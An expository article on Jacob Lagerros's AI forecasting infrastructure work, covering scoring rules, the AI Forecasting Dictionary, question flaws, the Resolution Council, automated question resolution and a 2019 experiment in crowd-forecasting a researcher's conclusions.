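# Jacob Lagerros: AI forecasting infrastructure and Lightcone

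## Who Jacob Lagerros is, and the problem of forecasting AI

In 2019 and 2020, Jacob Lagerros built tools for forecasting progress in artificial intelligence. He later worked at Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley, California. He posted on LessWrong and the related Effective Altruism Forum as jacobjacob. People who make decisions about AI safety want to know what AI systems will be able to do and when, but many of the questions they care about are too vague for anyone to check the answers. Lagerros's forecasting work dealt with this problem, and he did most of it with other people, chiefly Ben Goldhaber.

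### Career and funding to 2020

Lagerros came to forecasting through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their resources. In 2016 he co-directed EAGxOxford, one of the movement's conferences. From January to May 2017 he was secretary of the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer research group with £10,000 to give away as effectively as it could. In their *Oxford Prioritisation Project review*, Lagerros and Sittler (2017) concluded that the project's impact fell short of their expectations in many areas, though they thought they had learned a great deal and produced some useful quantitative models. He also wrote essays on LessWrong during these years.

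Lagerros and Goldhaber began work on Parallel Forecast in 2018, according to a timeline from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting software, runs QURI, which started in 2019 partly to host Parallel's future projects. Lagerros and Goldhaber sat on QURI's board and managed a separate budget there for Parallel, which later became inactive.

EA Grants, a funding programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid Lagerros a half-time salary. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, covered direct project expenses. Lagerros then dropped out of a Master's programme to work on forecasting full-time. Because of logistical trouble with other grantmakers during that change, he also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report lists $27,000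 for "Jacob L.", to cover food, board, travel and some financial slack over roughly the next twelve months.

In the application, Lagerros proposed a private platform where AI safety and policy researchers would have direct access to "a base of superforecaster-equivalents". Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Newcomers to effective altruism would do much of the forecasting, provided they were extremely well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He reasoned that the field gives up less when a newcomer spends an hour forecasting than when an established researcher does.

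Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, wrote that he "did not assess the grant in detail", because BERI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had already looked at the project more closely and Lagerros needed the money only because of the logistical trouble. Habryka also thought the work was useful, and had seen Lagerros run the Oxford conference competently and write thoughtful essays. Still, the grant is better evidence that Habryka trusted the two institutions than that he independently judged the plan would work.

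Habryka also said that his case for Lagerros resembled his case for two larger grants in the same round, $70,000 each to Gooen and to Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The three grants totaled $167,000, about a fifth of the money the fund paid out. Discussing Gooen's grant, Habryka said his biggest worry about prediction platforms was that hardly anyone ends up using them. Gooen's earlier product Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution, was well made but had faltered for lack of users.

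Metaculus was already helping Lagerros and Goldhaber set up Metaculus AI, a separate version of its site devoted to AI. On 30 January, Lagerros (2019) announced in *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform* that the site was live and asked for beta users. Its early members included superforecasters and researchers from OpenAI and UC Berkeley. Every two weeks the organisers gave prizes of $400 and $200 to the best commenters and held an online workshop.

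Metaculus' *Weekly forecasting sessions* (2019) lists the workshops, which were held every second Sunday from February to April despite the title. At the first, members improved a Guesstimate model of how soon someone could train a superhuman player of the video game StarCraft for under $10,000. So many people wanted to join the second that the organisers split it in two, with one group discussing the policy implications of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Later sessions covered the research progress of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and whether OpenAI's new for-profit company would spend its extra computing power on safety work. The workshops followed the format of team meetings in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, where such meetings had been one of the main ways of improving accuracy.

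Lagerros also tried to explain the field to people outside it. He published *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*, an edited transcript, because he saw a disconnect between how people working on forecasting thought about it and how everyone else did.

### Scoring a forecast

Some of those workshop topics were far too vague to score forecasts on. For instance, it is not obvious how to determine how much progress a research institute made in a year. A forecasting question asks about something uncertain in terms specific enough that someone can later score the answers. Turning a vague uncertainty into such a question is called operationalisation. Resolution means deciding how the question came out, under rules the writer states in advance.

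Once a question resolves, the organisers need a formula that turns each forecast into a score. One obvious formula rewards exaggeration because it awards points equal to the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points. If the same person claims to be certain that it will happen, they expect 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 points.

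Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to do best by stating their true beliefs. A standard example is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who put 100% on the actual outcome gets 0, the best possible score, and everyone else gets a negative number. For someone who believes an event is 70% likely, the possible reports compare as follows, using natural logarithms.

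| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity |

Forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe, whatever it is. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score peaks at q = p. Logarithmic scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily because the score falls without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero.

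The result assumes that forecasters want the highest expected score. In a contest that pays only the winner, a bold, dishonest forecast can give a better chance of winning than an honest one. The result also assumes that the question resolves, and in the way the forecaster understood it, which no scoring formula can ensure if the wording leaves the outcome open to dispute.

### The argument from scale

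*AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, a series of posts by Terraform and Goldhaber, argues for building shared tools. "Terraform" seems to be a later display name for Lagerros's account, since the jacobjacob profile lists the same posts. The series starts with three examples of how hard it is to write a question that is both important and possible to settle.

It matters a great deal whether AI will transform the world gradually, which is called a slow take-off, or suddenly. But two people could live through the same decade and disagree about whether the take-off had been slow.

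A more precise version of the question is whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Statistics could settle this question. The world economy has lately grown at around 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If the four-year doubling comes first, people will have some warning. But either event may be decades away, and Lagerros and Goldhaber doubted that standard forecasting methods would help much that far ahead.

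The third example is close to the one from the first Metaculus AI workshop. By the end of 2020, will there be a program that plays StarCraft II at least as well as DeepMind's AlphaStar and uses less than $10,000 of publicly available computing power? Forecasters can reason about this question and soon learn how well they did, but it is only loosely connected to what people wanted to know. Each rewording made the question easier to settle or forecast, and by the third version most of its original importance was gone.

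A single question could take many hours to write and test, and forecasting projects kept starting from scratch without recording what they had learned. This slow pace was a problem because Lagerros and Goldhaber thought far more than a few dozen questions were needed.

One of their reasons was that big questions keep dividing into smaller ones. Progress in AI depends on hardware, software and data. Hardware progress depends on economics and on how well algorithms can run in parallel. The economics has a supply side and a demand side, each of which interacts with regulation and innovation. This one line of questions already involves thousands of companies, laboratories and agencies and hundreds of possible measures.

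They also roughly estimated how long the forecasting could take. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had about 140 articles in its archive. If that was 10% of what the group needed to accomplish its mission, the full set would be 1,400 articles. If each article contained between 1 and 30 uncertain claims worth forecasting, there would be between 1,400 and 42,000 claims in total. The Good Judgment Project answered roughly 500 questions in four years, or 125 a year. At that pace, forecasting all the claims would take between about 11 and 336 years.

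They concluded from this that AI forecasting needed economies of scale. If someone spends a day defining "publicly available compute", the next writer should be able to reuse that definition. They found some support in SciCast, a science and technology forecasting tournament that ran from 2013 to 2015. Its organisers had stressed the value of question templates and a style guide for producing many questions.

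### How well the estimate holds up

The estimate multiplies one guess by another, and nobody measured the 10%. If AI Impacts had already written half of the articles it needed, the range would drop to between 280 and 8,400, and the low end would be less than the Good Judgment Project managed. The spread in the original range comes entirely from the assumption of 1 to 30 claims per article. The estimate also counts every claim as new, although articles on related subjects by the same group must often depend on the same uncertainties.

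Lagerros and Goldhaber conceded that forecasters could prune the list to the most important questions, but did not estimate how many would remain. If a tenth of the uncertainties account for most of the value, the original range falls to 140 to 4,200. Some uncertainties may not suit forecasting. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned, mixes ordinary forecasting questions with others that nobody could resolve and others that look more like research projects. One uncertainty may also need several questions, which would raise the total. For example, it would take many indicators like the StarCraft one to provide much evidence about slow take-off.

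The Good Judgment Project's 500 questions are also a doubtful measure of how many questions forecasters can handle, since they record only what one study did. Metaculus had already passed 1,000 questions by early 2019, with more than 120,000 predictions from about 10,000 registered users, according to its application to the Long-Term Future Fund. At that rate of about 120 predictions per question, 42,000 questions would need some five million predictions. Reusing definitions would only partly reduce this work, because forecasters who don't have to interpret a term afresh still have to research each answer.

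The estimate is therefore too rough to show whether a few hundred questions are needed or tens of thousands. Reuse would be worthwhile even at the low end. If a good question took five hours to write, to pick a number purely for illustration, 500 questions would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. But reuse only saves time where questions overlap. A careful definition of computing cost helps with every question about the price of training a system, but with hardly any about regulation.

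AI has since changed the economics of both writing and answering forecasting questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe language-model agents that research, write and later resolve questions. Their company, FutureSearch, used the system to produce and resolve 1,499 questions covering October to December 2025, slightly more than the low end of the 2019 estimate. AI can increasingly answer such questions too, though how well is disputed. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the site's top human forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026, while *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that AI has overtaken people, citing profits on prediction markets.

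Making questions easier to write weakens the argument that people must reuse them to save effort, but it helps less with choosing what to ask. The FutureSearch questions covered news, business and technology over a few months, a much easier setting than slow take-off. Even Metaculus, which has human curators, annuls roughly 8% of its questions for ambiguity or other faults, by FutureSearch's count. For the harder questions, somebody still has to decide what the words mean and who rules on doubtful cases. Lagerros and Goldhaber's answer was a dictionary of terms, a database of ready-made questions and a council of experts to settle disputes.

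## Defining and settling questions about AI

### The AI Forecasting Dictionary

With help from Metaculus AI users, Lagerros and Goldhaber wrote the AI Forecasting Dictionary, a free, open-source list of definitions for question writers to cite. According to Parallel, the company through which the pair worked, they only wanted definitions that picked out some natural category and that forecasters could use, not the one true meaning of each word or a consensus among AI researchers.

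The entry "Automatable" defines a job as automatable once a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, with at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the employee's cost. The date of automation is the first time a machine crosses that threshold, unless the question writer specifies otherwise. The entry gives elevator operator as an example from 2019, and ambulance driver and epidemiologist as jobs that don't qualify. Lagerros and Goldhaber adapted the definition from one by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy.

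The cost limit is very high. If an employee costs $50,000 a year, the job counts as automatable even if the machine costs $500 million a year. The definition is about whether machines can do the job at all, so a forecaster who is thinking of mass layoffs is answering a different question. The definition is also ambiguous, because the six months of training could mean the machine's or the employee's.

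Definitions like this sometimes need revising, but a revision is unfair to people who have already made forecasts under the old wording. Lagerros and Goldhaber therefore borrowed version numbers from software. Each release of the Dictionary has one, and writers add a tag such as "ai-dict-v0.4" to the end of a question so that whoever resolves it years later uses the definitions from that release. A writer who wants to depart from the standard meaning of a term puts a ^ after it to warn forecasters not to rely on the Dictionary's definition, but still has to explain what the term means. In one of their examples, someone expects unsupervised language models to be "human-level^" by 2024.

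Neither device helps much with a word that people use in incompatible ways. Parallel's *Open Problems*, a page on the Dictionary's website, lists four options for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) without choosing between them. The editors could number the competing definitions AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on, settle on one definition, or replace the word with narrower terms such as "high-level machine intelligence". The fourth option is to arrange the senses in a tree, where narrower terms inherit properties from broader ones, as classes do in object-oriented programming.

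Narrower terms are also difficult to define. Open Philanthropy's sample definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to outperform the median worker in 95% of occupations, with six months of training or less, at up to 10,000 times the cost. Changing these three numbers can make the definition cover very different things. Parallel considered letting question writers choose the numbers, for example by asking whether HLMI(0.95, 6, 10000) will exist by 2029. Readers could then see which numbers were chosen, but writers would still have to decide which to use.

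### How questions go wrong

A question can be bad even if its terms are well defined. Terraform and Goldhaber also released a database of 76 questions about AI progress, with detailed resolution conditions and spreadsheets of background data. While writing them, they found that most earlier public attempts, and many of their own, had flaws that made the answers less informative. They sorted these flaws into six kinds.

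Some questions are ambiguous because they depend on a term like "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge", which is knowledge that programmers build into a system rather than letting it learn. Others leave out a case. For example, a question might resolve "yes" if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. That condition doesn't cover an article showing that the software is better at transcribing HR meetings but worse in most other settings.

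A question can resolve exactly as written without telling people what they wanted to know. Someone who asks whether a government will have nationalised an AI lab by 2024 probably wants to know about state control of AI. But if the US government took over General Motors to rescue its car business, the answer would technically be yes, because GM has a research division for self-driving cars. Lagerros and Goldhaber adapted a similar example from a real Good Judgment Project question about deadly incidents in the South China Sea, a politically contested area. A battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have counted as such an incident.

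Sometimes a question's outcome depends mostly on an irrelevant cause. Lagerros and Goldhaber give the example of asking when a program without hardcoded knowledge will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. Players catapult birds at structures, so playing well requires planning and some understanding of physics. However, the yearly competition for Angry Birds programs attracted little interest, and performance had even declined. Forecasters could therefore more or less ignore the physics, because the answer depended on whether anyone with enough money and competence would work on the problem.

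Allan Dafoe, in a research agenda on AI governance, gives a test that covers both of these problems. Let E be the important event, or its near occurrence, and let Y be the event that the question asks about. Y is an accurate indicator of E if

P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1 and P(Y | E) ≈ 1.

Y should almost never happen without E and almost always happen with it. The GM question fails the first condition, and the Angry Birds question fails the second.

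The test matters because forecasters only supply a probability for Y, which is P(Y | E)P(E) + P(Y | not E)P(not E). If both conditions hold, this is close to P(E), and readers can treat the forecast as a forecast of E. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that E has a 20% chance, and that Y happens in 90% of cases with E and 30% of cases without it. A perfect forecaster would then put Y at 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 42%, more than double the chance of E.

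A badly chosen threshold can also spoil a question. A forecast of whether global investment in AI research will be below $100 trillion in 2021 isn't useful, though a threshold between about $30 billion and $1 trillion might have been interesting. The problem is less obvious when the question is when 100% of jobs will be automatable. The last few jobs may take much longer to automate for uninteresting reasons (Lagerros and Goldhaber give the example of underwater basket weaving), so the answer could be very different for 99.999%.

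Some questions reward dishonest answers even under a proper scoring rule. On a question about whether the world will end in 2024, forecasters do best by giving the lowest probability the platform allows, because nobody would be around to receive a bad score if it did. The expected log score is normally p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), where p is the probability the forecaster believes and q is the one they report. Here the first term drops out, and the second is highest at q = 0 whatever p is. Metaculus warns its question writers about the opposite case, where a question has no clear way to resolve "no". If the only realistic outcomes are "yes" and no score, the second term drops out and forecasters do best by answering 100%.

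### A school mathematics exam

Lagerros and Goldhaber rated each question in the database for how well it avoided these flaws. One that they rated "high" asks whether a neural network will score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. It has three routes to "yes":

1. There is a credible report of a score of at least 70% on the tests from a 2019 DeepMind paper.
2. A council of experts judges it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
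3. The council judges, with 95% confidence, that a result on some other benchmark is equally impressive.

The second route covers the Angry Birds problem, where nobody bothers to try, and the third covers the possibility that researchers switch to a different test.

The DeepMind problems, from *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019), are computer-generated and mostly school-level, ranging from arithmetic to probability. An answer is correct only if it matches the right one character for character. Interpolation tests contain new problems of the types that the model saw in training, while extrapolation tests go beyond the training problems, for example with larger numbers. The paper's best model, a Transformer (the kind of neural network behind modern language models), scored 76% on interpolation and 50% on extrapolation.

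The paper behind the question already contained a score above 70%. Lagerros and Goldhaber's published summary did not specify which tests had to reach that level, and the answer depends on it. In October 2019, *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) reported higher scores of 82% on the interpolation tests and 55% on the extrapolation tests. The answer is still "no" if a model must reach 70% on both, or if the two scores are averaged, which gives 68%. But an average over all the individual tests would pass, because 56 of them are interpolation tests and only a few are extrapolation tests.

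The word "exam" could also mean a real school exam. Saxton and colleagues tried their model on 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds, excluding any with graphs, tables or other figures. It got 14 right, or 35%, equivalent to an E grade. The models were also sensitive to how a question was written. One correctly calculated 17 × 4 as 68, but answered 69 when the final full stop was missing.

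Other benchmarks would not have made the council's job much easier. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (March 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions, which test whether a model can find and combine methods rather than just calculate. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt put the best accuracy on them at 7%. A Google model later scored 50.3%, years earlier than forecasters had expected. But competition problems are harder than ordinary exam questions, so a model that scored 7% on them might still have passed a normal exam.

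Lagerros and Goldhaber do not appear to have published an official resolution. The question probably resolved "yes" by the first route, since one natural reading of that route was true from the start. Anyone who took that "yes" to mean that neural networks could get 70% on a real school exam would have been wrong. The question had the same flaw as the GM example, even though its writers considered it robust. They did point out a related weakness they could not fix. Picking the best score on a benchmark partly selects for models that have overfitted to it, so the winner may be less capable than it looks.

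### The Resolution Council

Lagerros and Goldhaber were setting up the expert council in the mathematics question, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, as a service for any forecasting project. They wanted it to settle four kinds of question that are hard to resolve by looking up a fact.

Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if someone had tried. Suppose that in 2000, a forecaster predicts that by 2020 a program will play the board game Othello at a superhuman level, having learned only by playing against itself. By 2020 this was very plausibly achievable with the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned other board games this way. But nobody had bothered to build a powerful Othello version, so strictly speaking the forecast was wrong. Lagerros and Goldhaber would instead ask whether an attempt with 2020 technology and stated resources would seem more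 than 95% likely to succeed.

Similarity questions compare results from different tests, such as an agent's performance on a new version of the game Dota and that of OpenAI's system on Dota 2. Definition-of-terms questions deal with borderline cases, such as how much programmers can shape a system's rewards before it no longer counts as learning "from first principles". Valuation questions require an overall judgement, such as how plausible a research agenda will seem to a particular evaluator in three years. Lagerros also tried valuation questions in an experiment with a single researcher as the evaluator.

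Parallel planned to start with at least five members and perhaps grow to 20 or more. Members needed a technical background in AI, at the level of a PhD student or above, and Parallel wanted a range of organisations and research fields. They would publicly pledge to answer to the best of their ability on a set date. Members would meet about once a quarter and spend five to nine hours on each batch of questions, including overheads, for a symbolic fee. Projects submitted questions through Parallel's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* form, which asked for each question's exact wording. Forecasters were also supposed to know this wording. Parallel chose which requests to accept and prepared the background reading.

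The council would decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, and members did not have to justify their votes. With a threshold like 95%, this can produce a "yes" even when the council's average confidence is much lower. For example, if three members are 96% confident, the other two are 50% confident, and each votes "yes" only if they are above 95%, the verdict is "yes" with an average confidence of about 78%.

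A more basic objection is that forecasters end up predicting the opinions of some AI researchers rather than anything about AI. A forecaster who is 95% sure that the Othello program was feasible, but thinks the council gets such questions right only 90% of the time, should put the chance of a verdict of "feasible" at 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Readers can't tell from this number how much of the doubt is about Othello and how much is about the council.

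Lagerros and Goldhaber recognised the problem in valuation questions and gave two conditions for avoiding it. Forecasting the underlying matter should generally be easier and take fewer resources than forecasting the evaluators' opinions, and the evaluations should track something important and natural that is hard to define. The first condition seems realistic for Othello, where a forecaster would learn more by studying game-playing programs than the council. It is much more doubtful for the plausibility of a research agenda, where the evaluator's past writing may be the best guide.

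Lagerros and Goldhaber suggested picking the voters for each verdict at random if the council had many members, which would make it less worthwhile to study any one of them. But if members never have to give reasons, forecasters will struggle to learn what standard the members apply.

Ordinary questions often need a judge too, and it can be worse to find this out late. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for less than $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to decide. With a council, forecasters would at least know in advance who would settle such doubts.

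### What became of the tools

The Dictionary was at version 0.3.0 when Lagerros and Goldhaber announced it. According to Parallel's website, David Manheim was developing it further, but no later release or outside project using the version tags has been found. The question database had some use from the start, because several of its questions came with forecasts and discussion on Metaculus AI, where forecasters had helped improve the wording. Its later use is hard to trace. Parallel also promised a public database of the council's requests and verdicts, but no verdicts have been found.

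The idea of a council reappeared in *AI safety forecasting questions*, the list from 2023. Many of its questions rely on a "resolution council", for example to estimate how much computing power went into the largest training run. But the list has its own definition of automation, which compares the human hours needed to produce the outputs of 2023 with the hours needed to produce them later. On this definition a kind of work can be 95% automated, whereas under the Dictionary's entry a job either is automatable or isn't. The newer definition may well be more useful, but writing it from scratch is the sort of repeated work that Lagerros and Goldhaber hoped to prevent.

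Metaculus now has its own standard definitions for question writers and its own Resolution Councils of one or more people. It reserves the councils for questions that could be among the top 1% on the site in impact. Its administrators resolve the other questions. Under the Metaculus guidelines for writers, they reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort.

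In a dispute, the administrators stick as closely as possible to a reasonable reading of the written conditions, because forecasters relied on them. If it is unclear what happened, they resolve the question as Ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the question didn't allow for them, they annul it. Forecasters get no score in either case. Administrators can also clarify an open question, preferably soon after it opens, and can change a resolution that turns out to be wrong.

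This system is more modest than the one Parallel had in mind. Annulment is fair to forecasters, but it leaves the question unanswered. Metaculus also wants questions to be about objective facts, which excludes much of what Parallel's council was meant to settle.

### Automatic question writing and resolution

FutureSearch has since automated much of the routine work. Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, from which language-model agents wrote 14,073 candidate questions. Other agents checked each candidate for quality and ambiguity, and for whether an agent could resolve it. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions.

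Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro later resolved the questions, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker for the 131 on which they disagreed. To measure the error rate, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. The system had made four mistakes, giving wrong answers to two questions and answering two others that it should have annulled. The expert annulled three questions in total.

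From these results, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulling and that the system resolves 4.9% incorrectly. These figures are slightly higher than the raw rates because the researchers assumed beforehand that every error rate was equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the sample, so four errors in 100 become five in 102.

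They conclude that their annulment rate compares favourably with Metaculus's 8%. But with only 100 questions checked, the 95% interval for the FutureSearch rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates could be the same. The FutureSearch questions also resolved within about three months, while many Metaculus questions stay open much longer, which leaves more time for something unexpected to happen. When Bosse and colleagues asked expert forecasters to review 149 of the questions, the experts rejected 8% of them as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

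The system is particularly bad at recognising broken questions. It annulled five of 1,499, while a rate of 3.9% would imply about 58. All five came from Opus 4.5. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any, because they tended to accept search results at face value. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* adds that agents find it hard to establish that something did not happen, because an obscure bureaucratic event may have happened even if it doesn't show up in a search.

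The largest groups of questions were about regulation, US government policy and markets. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news articles favoured current affairs over science and technology. A search agent can usually find out whether a regulator has acted, but a person or an AI system would still have to judge whether a superhuman Othello program would have worked if someone had built one.

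## Predicting a researcher's conclusions: the 2019 crowd experiment

Lagerros and Goldhaber designed the Resolution Council so that people could forecast expert judgements as well as facts. In 2019 Lagerros helped test that idea on a smaller scale, with one researcher instead of a panel and with economic history as the subject instead of AI.

The researcher was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, known for "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she checks a few of a book's claims to judge its reliability. Lagerros, Ozzie Gooen, Nuño Sempere and Van Nostrand described the experiment in two posts in December 2019. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* explains why the method might be useful, and *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* gives the design and results. Sempere also plotted the data. The team used many forecasters to extend the work of one trusted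 researcher, and called this "amplification" because it resembled ideas from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

### How the experiment worked

Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe since 1750, and added one about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that Britain's laws before the industrial revolution were better for industry than those on the Continent. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate, her prior.

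The estimates were usually probability distributions rather than single numbers. Van Nostrand spread her belief over the range from 0% to 100% to show what probability she expected to give the claim after ten more hours of research. A narrow peak at 70% meant she expected to end up close to 70%, while a wide hump meant research could easily change her mind.

Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. They used Foretold, an online platform Gooen was developing, which accepted whole distributions as forecasts. The 19 forecasters came from a mailing list of people recruited at effective altruism events and on other forecasting sites. Some were about as good as superforecasters, and others had little experience. Each received a base fee and a bonus based on how far they beat the aggregate, a simple average of everyone's forecasts.

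Van Nostrand used a random number generator to choose eight of the ten claims and spent six hours researching them. She started with a list of the forecasters' sources and reasoning, from which the organisers had removed probabilities and overall opinions. For example, one forecaster thought the claim about British law was probably true because the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had weakened the monarchy and strengthened merchants. Van Nostrand saw this history but not the forecaster's conclusion. Once she had decided, she could read all the forecasts and change her mind, but she never did.

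She later spent three more hours on each of two claims. For the other six, she reread her notes after a week and gave new estimates. Lagerros and colleagues found her highly consistent, which makes her a stable target for forecasters but doesn't show that she was right about the history.

### Why random sampling lets the method scale

Forecasters did not know which claims Van Nostrand would research, so they had a reason to work on all of them. If she checks a claim with probability k, a forecaster's expected bonus for that claim is k times what it would be if she were certain to check it. The best forecast is therefore the same however small k is.

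With eight checks among 10 claims, k is 0.8. With eight among 100, k falls to 0.08, and the organisers would have to pay ten times as much per checked claim to keep the expected bonus, and so the incentive to put in effort, the same. Van Nostrand would still work only six hours. The method therefore needs less of the researcher's time, but it does need prize money and competent forecasters.

Forecasters might not work as hard for an 8% chance of a large bonus as for an 80% chance of a small one. The experiment barely tested this, because Van Nostrand checked four-fifths of the claims.

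### How well the forecasters did

The recruited forecasters' combined predictions had an average log score of about −0.5, where 0 is perfect. Van Nostrand's priors scored around −4. So did a second group of forecasters, whom the organisers hired through Positly, a website for finding paid study participants.

Lagerros and colleagues explained these numbers by comparing −0.5 to assigning a 70% probability to something that happens, and −4 to assigning it about 5%. These comparisons fit base-2 logarithms, but one of the organisers wrote in a comment that they had used the natural logarithm.

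| Log score | Equivalent probability, base 2 | Equivalent probability, natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71% | 61% |
| −4 | 6% | 2% |

The base doesn't affect who did better, since changing it multiplies every score by the same number. The comparison is only rough, because the forecasts and outcomes were both distributions.

The organisers added the Positly group after the original experiment had finished. They paid these crowdworkers about $15 an hour, with $35 bonuses for the top three. The crowdworkers put in less effort than the recruited forecasters and did not know that Van Nostrand would be judging the claims. They also never used the more flexible kinds of distribution, which can protect a forecaster against large losses.

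The recruited forecasters were probably better than the other group at predicting Van Nostrand. Both groups forecast the same eight claims, and the recruited forecasters did better on every one. If the groups were equally good and the claims were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. The groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for about 80% to 90% of the experiment, but that doesn't rule out a difference. The experiment can't show whether the recruited forecasters did better because of skill, effort or knowing whom they were predicting.

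It is also unclear how much of the forecasters' advantage over her priors came from knowledge. Lagerros and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have helped mostly by adding uncertainty, and they noticed that averaging forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them. Someone who gives only 0.1% to the tenth of the scale containing the answer gets a base-2 log score of about −10. Averaging that forecast equally with a flat one raises the probability to about 5% and the score to −4.3, with no added knowledge of history. A few overconfident priors could therefore account for much of the forecasters' advantage.

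In two earlier trials with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, the aggregate forecasts predicted Van Nostrand's evaluations poorly. The later success may mean that the method needs more effort, but with eight claims it could also have been partly luck. The organisers called the project an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment and published all the data so that readers could check for selective reporting.

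### Was it worth the cost?

Lagerros and colleagues compared the forecasters with simply asking Van Nostrand:

benefit-cost ratio = (forecasters' value ÷ her value) ÷ (forecasters' cost ÷ her cost).

To measure value, they treated the mean of her final distribution as the correct answer and scored her prior against it. They calculated how much the aggregate improved on that score and divided this by how much her final distribution improved on it, weighting claims by importance. To measure cost, they surveyed participants to estimate what everyone's time was worth, including the good they might otherwise have done with it. They left out the organisers' time.

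The aggregate cost 120% as much as Van Nostrand's research. Part 1 gives the benefit-cost ratio as 73% in one place and 72% in another, which implies that the forecasters provided 86% to 88% as much value as her research. On these figures, paying Van Nostrand would have been a better way to get a few claims checked. The crowdworkers' ratio was negative because they gave the mean of her final distribution a lower probability than her prior did.

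The value measure may be unfair to the forecasters. As a reader pointed out, the organisers had asked them to predict Van Nostrand's whole distribution, but the measure uses only its mean. A forecaster who correctly predicted that she would remain uncertain could score worse than one who wrongly predicted a sharp peak around the same mean.

Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so 19 forecasters may have been far more than necessary. If two forecasters cost 2/19 as much as the whole group, they would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand. If they also supplied half the group's value, or about 43% of hers, the ratio of value to cost would be 3.4. This estimate is optimistic, because the first person to predict was often one of the best, and early forecasters may have done more research than those who could start from the existing average. Still, it suggests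 that the whole group's ratio of 72% was due more to the experiment's design than to the method.

The organisers also doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results, because the scoring had been too harsh. The increase came too late to affect anyone's effort, and it doesn't change the 120% figure, which is based on the value of people's time. But a repeat might need a larger budget to attract the same people.

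### Scored forecasts as a prediction market

In a comment on Part 1, one of the organisers explained that a forecasting contest can be equivalent to a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. In such a contest, forecasters take turns updating a shared forecast, and each receives the new forecast's score minus the previous one's. The experiment's bonuses used a similar idea but compared people with the aggregate rather than with the previous forecast.

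Suppose one share in outcome i pays $1 if i happens, and an automated market maker sells the shares. Let x_i be the number sold so far, and C(x) the total that traders have paid for them, up to a constant. If i happens, traders as a group have gained x_i − C(x). For this to match a log score, it must equal b ln(p_i), where p_i is the current probability of i and the constant b sets the size of the stakes. Rearranging gives

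p_i = exp((x_i − C)/b).

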